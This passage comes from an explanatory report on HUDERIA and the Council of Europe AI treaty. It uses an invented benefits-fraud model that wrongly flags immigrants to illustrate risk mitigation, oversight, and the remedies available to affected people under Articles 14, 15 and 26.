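| Frauds found | 1,000 | 900 |
| False flags | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| False flags among 20,000 immigrants | 1,500 (7.5%) | 400 (2%) |
| False flags among 80,000 others | 1,500 (1.9%) | 1,100 (1.4%) |

The retrained model misses 100 frauds that the first model found, but it halves the false flags and greatly narrows the gap between the two groups. Immigrants are still more exposed, and the agency's lawyers have to decide whether the remaining difference is lawful. The managers should also return to the zero questions. The model finds 200 more frauds a year than checking tax records does, but it also leads to 1,500 investigations of innocent people. HUDERIA contains no rule for deciding whether finding the extra frauds justifies those investigations.

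A good plan can still fail in practice. If caseworkers have five minutes to review each flag, they will probably approve most of them, and the human check will be mostly a formality.

### Repeated review

The team should plan to keep reviewing the system until the agency retires it. HUDERIA sets no interval, so the team chooses the review dates and the events that trigger an early review. Such events might include a change in the data, a new use of the model, a security flaw, a harmful incident or a new law. Reviewers need current information about errors and complaints, and they update the mitigation plan if necessary.

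The benefits agency could compare the rates of false flags between groups every three months, and suspend the model if one group's rate reached twice the other's, a threshold the agency would choose itself. It should also hold an early review if parliament changed the rules on reporting income, because the model would have learned from claims made under the old rules. Reviews can easily lapse when the project team moves on and nobody else is responsible for them.

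### The pilot, the training and the unfinished Model

Andorra, Canada, Israel, Japan, Moldova, the Netherlands and Ukraine volunteered to try out the draft in June and July 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024), five of the seven states supplied their own cases, some in use and some under development, and the Turing Institute gave the other two a mock case. The programme consisted of a one-hour introduction, four three-hour online workshops and a feedback session.

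The organisers used the feedback to improve the draft, but the report contains no findings about the individual systems, such as whether a team changed or abandoned one. The pilot therefore provides little evidence that HUDERIA prevents harm. In September 2024, CAI delegates criticised the draft and asked for a more user-friendly core text of at most 25 pages, clearer guidance on calibrating risk, and attention to whether a project should go ahead at all. The adopted version has 23 pages and includes the zero questions, but it leaves users to calibrate risk themselves.

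About 90 people, including staff of justice ministries, data protection authorities and security services, attended the HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg from 16 to 18 June 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), the first feedback was positive, and several delegations were learning about the method for the first time. Ukraine has also piloted the method with start-ups in its regulatory sandbox.

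The HUDERIA Model, the practical guidance meant to accompany the methodology, was only partly complete in April 2026. The Council of Europe had promised it for 2025 in *HUDERIA* (2024). In November 2025 the CAI adopted one part, the COBRA Resources, which offer structured questions, explanations and examples. The Ministers' Deputies "took note" of them on 25 February 2026, in the decision recorded as the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026). A Council of Europe news item of the same day uses the word "approved", but the decision is the more reliable source.

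The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) shows that CDNET, the CAI's successor, was still working on the rest that April. CDNET was revising the guidance on stakeholder engagement and discussing roles and responsibilities, procurement, and compatibility with other standards. It postponed the documentation templates and aimed to have the part on roles ready to adopt at its October 2026 meeting. A benefits agency therefore had official help with COBRA, but the guidance on what to demand from a supplier was unfinished.

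### Whether a voluntary method can change much

The agencies that most need an outside check may have the least reason to use HUDERIA carefully. In the invented case, the agency chose its own team, judged its own evidence and decided whether 1,500 false flags were acceptable. It could have skipped the meetings with claimants, and HUDERIA did not require it to publish anything.

Some governments set firmer tests. At the 2025 EuroDIG session, the AI policy expert Murielle Popa-Fabre described Chinese rules that require a system to answer 90% of 1,000 test questions acceptably before it reaches the market.

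The main reply, from Pak's slides, is that national authorities are better placed to make the regulatory choices because they know their own political, economic and social conditions. He also wanted to avoid excessive administrative burdens. Jordi Ascensi Sala, the head of Andorra's delegation, argued at EuroDIG that this matters especially for small companies and municipalities, which need training tools and shared libraries to use the method.

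These are good reasons to let states choose their methods, but they do not justify letting an agency be the only judge of its own work. A state can fit HUDERIA to its law and still require public bodies to publish their assessments or submit them to an independent authority. Several organisations that sought observer status at CDNET in 2026 said they use or draw on HUDERIA, so there is some voluntary use. But most of the organisations admitted were advocacy groups or professional and standards bodies, so their interest is weak evidence of what public agencies will do.

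### Combining HUDERIA with EU assessments

HUDERIA will probably have the most effect where the law already requires an assessment. The CAI intended HUDERIA to be compatible with other frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and the Explanatory Report allows Parties to use data protection law to implement the treaty. An agency in the EU can therefore keep one set of documents, as long as it checks each law's requirements separately.

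The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment covers the purpose of the processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the safeguards. For this assessment, the benefits agency could take its description of the data from COBRA and the figures on false flags from the risk and impact assessment. HUDERIA would also cover democracy, the rule of law, and whether to use AI at all.

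Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. A model that helps an agency decide whether to reduce or reclaim benefits would probably count as high-risk. The agency must describe how it will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results. It can reuse the parts of its data protection assessment that overlap, and a thorough HUDERIA assessment would provide much of the rest.

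Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so an agency should check the current text before relying on that date.

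## What a person affected by an AI system can do

Even after the mitigation plan, the retrained model in the benefits case wrongly flags 1,500 people a year. Articles 14 and 15 of the Framework Convention cover what these people can do. Article 14 requires remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, and supports these remedies with duties on records, information and complaints. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which are guarantees about how a person is treated when AI affects their rights.

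Bartholin does not appear to have commented publicly on either article, though his conference panels may have touched on them. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) transcribes a June 2024 session where negotiators discussed the treaty. He was not on the panel but was apparently in the audience, and the head of the Canadian delegation thanked him from the stage.

### From the record to the complaint

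Suppose one of the 1,500 is Leila, an immigrant who cleans offices for two companies, and that the treaty is in force in her country. One employer pays her February wages late, so two months' pay reaches her account in March. The model finds more income than she reported and flags her. A caseworker with five minutes for the file approves the flag, and the agency cuts her income support by €300 a month. In its letter, the agency cites only "irregularities in your income".

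Leila will normally have to rely on her country's own law, because Articles 14 and 15 set out what states must provide. Courts in some countries can apply a treaty directly, but they would find it difficult with duties this general.

The first supporting duty in Article 14 of the Council of Europe's treaty is documentation. A Party must ensure that there is a record of relevant information about any system that could significantly affect human rights, and about how people use it. The article does not list what the record should contain. To give Leila a fair chance, the agency would need to describe the model, including its purpose, data and error rates, most of which it could take from its HUDERIA assessment. It would also need to record the details of her case, including the date, the score, the payments that raised it and what the caseworker checked. If the software stores only a yes or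 a no, nobody can later work out why it flagged her, and the other duties in Article 14 will not help her much.

The information must then reach the "bodies authorised to access" it. National law decides which bodies these are, and they could include courts, auditors and the data protection authority. These bodies can see information that Leila cannot, such as how often the model wrongly flags immigrants.

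The people affected must also receive the information, but only "where appropriate and applicable". The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report accepts exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests, as far as human rights law allows them. The agency could reasonably withhold from claimants the exact score that triggers a flag, since fraudsters could use it, and still disclose it to a supervisor. It would be much harder to justify hiding from Leila which of her payments caused the trouble.

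The information she receives must be enough for her to contest the decision. According to the Explanatory Report, it should suit the context, be clear and meaningful, and be usable in the proceedings. The agency should therefore tell her that a model flagged her file because of the March deposits, what the caseworker concluded, and how she can challenge the result. She could answer with two payslips and would not need the source code. A statement that the system "considers income, household and payment history" would be equally true of all 100,000 claimants, so it would give her nothing to contest.

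The information must also allow Leila to contest the use of the system itself, "where relevant and appropriate". She might argue, for example, that the agency should not use a model that wrongly flags immigrants more often than other people. Her own file would not prove this, so she would need the error rates for each group.

Finally, Leila must have "an effective possibility" to complain to the competent authorities. Depending on the country, she might go to the agency's review office and then a tribunal, or to an ombudsman or the data protection authority. The Explanatory Report describes an effective remedy as one that can directly put the situation right, so somebody must be able to restore her payments. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations is not enough if the agency can ignore them. A tribunal may be able to overrule the agency, but if it has nobody who understands the model,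 it might accept the agency's account.

The Explanatory Report adds that effective redress may sometimes include complaints by public interest organisations, if national law allows them. Such complaints could matter here because Leila knows only about her own case, while the migrants' group that the agency consulted may hear from dozens of people with the same problem. Article 17 also requires Parties to implement the treaty without discrimination, so a complaints procedure that excluded foreign nationals would be hard to defend.

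### Human review and notice

When an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights, Article 15 requires each Party to ensure that the people affected have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights under the applicable law. The article does not name any, but the main example in the Explanatory Report is human oversight, including review of a decision by a person before or after it takes effect. The negotiators deleted an explicit right to human review from the draft, so it appears only in the report, as a non-binding suggestion.

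However, the commentary says that, where appropriate, reviewers should have the competence, training and authority for the role, and that the system should respond to them and have built-in limits it cannot override. Leila's caseworker had the authority to reject the flag but not the time to check it. A second official who looked at the payslips would come closer to what the drafters describe.

Article 15(2) requires each Party to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system and not a human. The drafters thought that chatbots on government websites would probably require such a notice. They did not intend the duty to apply where the use of AI is obvious, or where a notice would defeat the purpose of the system, as in some police work.

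If Leila asks the agency's chatbot about her letter, it should tell her that it is a machine. But this paragraph does not entitle her to know about the fraud model, because it scores her in the background and she never interacts with it. To find out that the model exists, she depends on the weaker duty in Article 14, which applies only "where appropriate and applicable". Arguably the stronger duty should apply to the score, since a person is less likely to notice a score than a chatbot.

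### The limits in the wording

The duties on documentation and information apply only to systems with the "potential to significantly affect human rights". The word "potential" helps claimants because the agency must start keeping records before the model has harmed anyone. The test is also about the system, so Leila does not have to show that losing €300 a month is serious in itself. The general safeguards in Article 15 are narrower, applying where a system "significantly impacts" the enjoyment of rights.

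Each Party decides which systems meet these thresholds, in view of the context and its existing human rights law. A Party could hardly leave out the benefits model, because the Explanatory Report lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses that could lead to human rights violations. A program that only sorts the agency's incoming post is a harder case. If it regularly put foreign-language letters at the bottom of the pile, the delay would cost some people money, but a government might still say that the effect on human rights was not significant, and those people might never learn that AI was involved.

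The clause on complaints does not require the AI system to have a significant effect. But the Explanatory Report states that systems without a significant effect fall outside the "specific new obligations", and a government could use this to refuse a complaint. The claimant would have the better argument, because the treaty text takes priority over the Explanatory Report.

The system must also have made the decision or "substantially informed" it. Parties may define this phrase too, and the agency could argue that the model only makes suggestions and the caseworker decides. That argument is not very convincing if caseworkers approve almost every flag. Under this condition, people whom the agency investigates and then clears may have no decision to contest, even if they spent weeks collecting documents.

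The most important limit is probably that the treaty relies on remedies that already exist. Under Article 14, a Party must provide remedies only as far as its international obligations already require, and these must be "consistent with its domestic legal system". The drafters expected Parties to apply their existing frameworks to AI. If Leila can already appeal to an independent tribunal, the treaty should strengthen her appeal by giving her better information. In a country that offers only a slow internal review, the government might claim that its legal system allows nothing more.

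The Explanatory Report answers that references to domestic law should count only where that law protects human rights better than international law does. This is hard to reconcile with Article 14, where the reference to the domestic legal system reads like a restriction. The stronger answer is that the government's other human rights obligations still apply. Under Article 21, nothing in the treaty limits the rights that people have under national law or other agreements, so the treaty cannot leave Leila worse off.

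If a private bank used a similar model to refuse her a loan, she could not rely on these safeguards in full unless her country had extended them to private actors.

### Independent oversight under Article 26

Article 26 is worded more firmly, imposing two duties without the qualifier "as appropriate". Each Party "shall" set up or choose at least one effective mechanism for monitoring compliance. It must also ensure that these mechanisms work independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need.

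The oversight body must be functionally independent, with enough distance from the relevant parts of the government and parliament to do its work properly. It does not have to be a separate institution, because the Explanatory Report allows oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI. An audit unit inside the welfare ministry might therefore qualify if the minister could not change its findings or punish it for them, but it should not qualify if it reported to the managers who bought the model.

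Most Parties will probably give the work to existing bodies, such as data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions. This saves money, and they already know the law, but each deals with only part of the problem. In Leila's case, the data protection authority might examine the use of her bank records, and the equality body might examine the difference between immigrants and others, but nobody might examine the five-minute reviews. Article 26 requires Parties to help such bodies cooperate "where practicable".

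Expertise may be the harder requirement to meet. The drafters mention knowledge of human rights as well as technical proficiency. An authority that cannot test a model has to trust the agency's figures. A government that assigned the task to an authority without adding staff would struggle to show that it had complied.

Article 26 does not require the oversight body to decide individual complaints. The Explanatory Report suggests that people may be able to complain to that body (the commentary refers to Article 25 here, apparently by mistake), but a Party can keep oversight and complaint handling separate. Leila might then win her appeal without anyone telling the oversight body that the model had made a mistake.

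### Complaints beyond the national courts

The treaty does not give individuals a way to complain to an international body. Article 29 covers only disputes between Parties, which must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. If they agree, they can take the dispute to the Conference of the Parties, which has only a consultative role. Another government could raise Leila's case this way, but it is unlikely to do so over one person's benefits.

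If her country belongs to the Council of Europe, she can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. She would have to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, because the court has no jurisdiction to find a breach of the AI treaty. She would first have to use the effective remedies available at home, and then apply within four months of the final national decision. The court can treat a benefit that national law entitles a person to as a possession, so she could argue that the agency interfered with her property. She might also argue that the agency discriminated against her, or that she had no effective remedy.

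A judgment in Leila's favour would bind the state, and the court could award her compensation. The Committee of Ministers would supervise the government's response, which might include changing the law for everyone in her position. But the court is not a further appeal body, so it would not recalculate her benefits, and it would not normally tell the agency which model to use. It can also reject a case if the applicant has suffered no significant disadvantage. Leila would probably wait years for a judgment, and she would still have to pay rent every month.

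The two treaties can still influence each other. The drafters deliberately took the language of Article 14 from existing human rights treaties, including the European Convention's article on effective remedies. National judges can therefore use the Strasbourg case law to decide whether a remedy for an AI decision is good enough. The Strasbourg court, in turn, often considers other treaties when it interprets the European Convention. It could refer to Articles 14 and 15 when deciding how much an authority must explain, although it doesn't have to.

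People outside Europe have fewer options. Of the five signatories outside the Council of Europe, Canada and Uruguay allow individuals to complain to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, whose findings do not bind states in the way a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights does. Israel, Japan and the United States do not accept such complaints.

### Whether procedural rights are enough

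*The Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an article on health rights, criticises the treaty as "a primarily procedural step". It argues that the treaty gives patients new procedural safeguards but does not adapt their rights to the digital context.

Mario Hernández Ramos, then head of the Spanish delegation, told the EuroDIG session in 2024 that some negotiators had hoped for a specific bill of rights on AI. They gave up the idea because several governments had no national law on AI yet and would accept only general principles. At the same session, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked what a binding treaty adds if states have so much freedom in implementing it. David Fairchild, the head of the Canadian delegation, replied that a limited treaty was better than none and that later protocols could improve the text.

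Jasper Finke of the German delegation also called these provisions "procedural rights and safeguards" when he presented the treaty at EuroDIG in 2025. He listed documentation, complaints and the notice about AI, and added that exceptions are possible. So the critics and at least one negotiator agree that the provisions are procedural, but disagree mainly about their value.

The best defence is in the Explanatory Report, which points out that AI systems are often opaque and that the organisation using one knows far more about it than the people it affects. Those people may not realise that a system has harmed them, or may lack the information they need to exercise their rights. Leila had a right to her full benefit, but she could not exercise it until she knew about the March deposits. She then needed only two payslips to do so.

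This defence works well for factual mistakes, where the law already supports the claimant, but less well when the claimant objects to the model itself. Even if Leila obtained the error rates for each group, whether the difference was unlawful would depend on her country's discrimination law and the European Convention, not on Articles 14 and 15. The two articles also leave it to her to notice the error, understand the explanation and complain in time, and many of the other people who were wrongly flagged probably won't.
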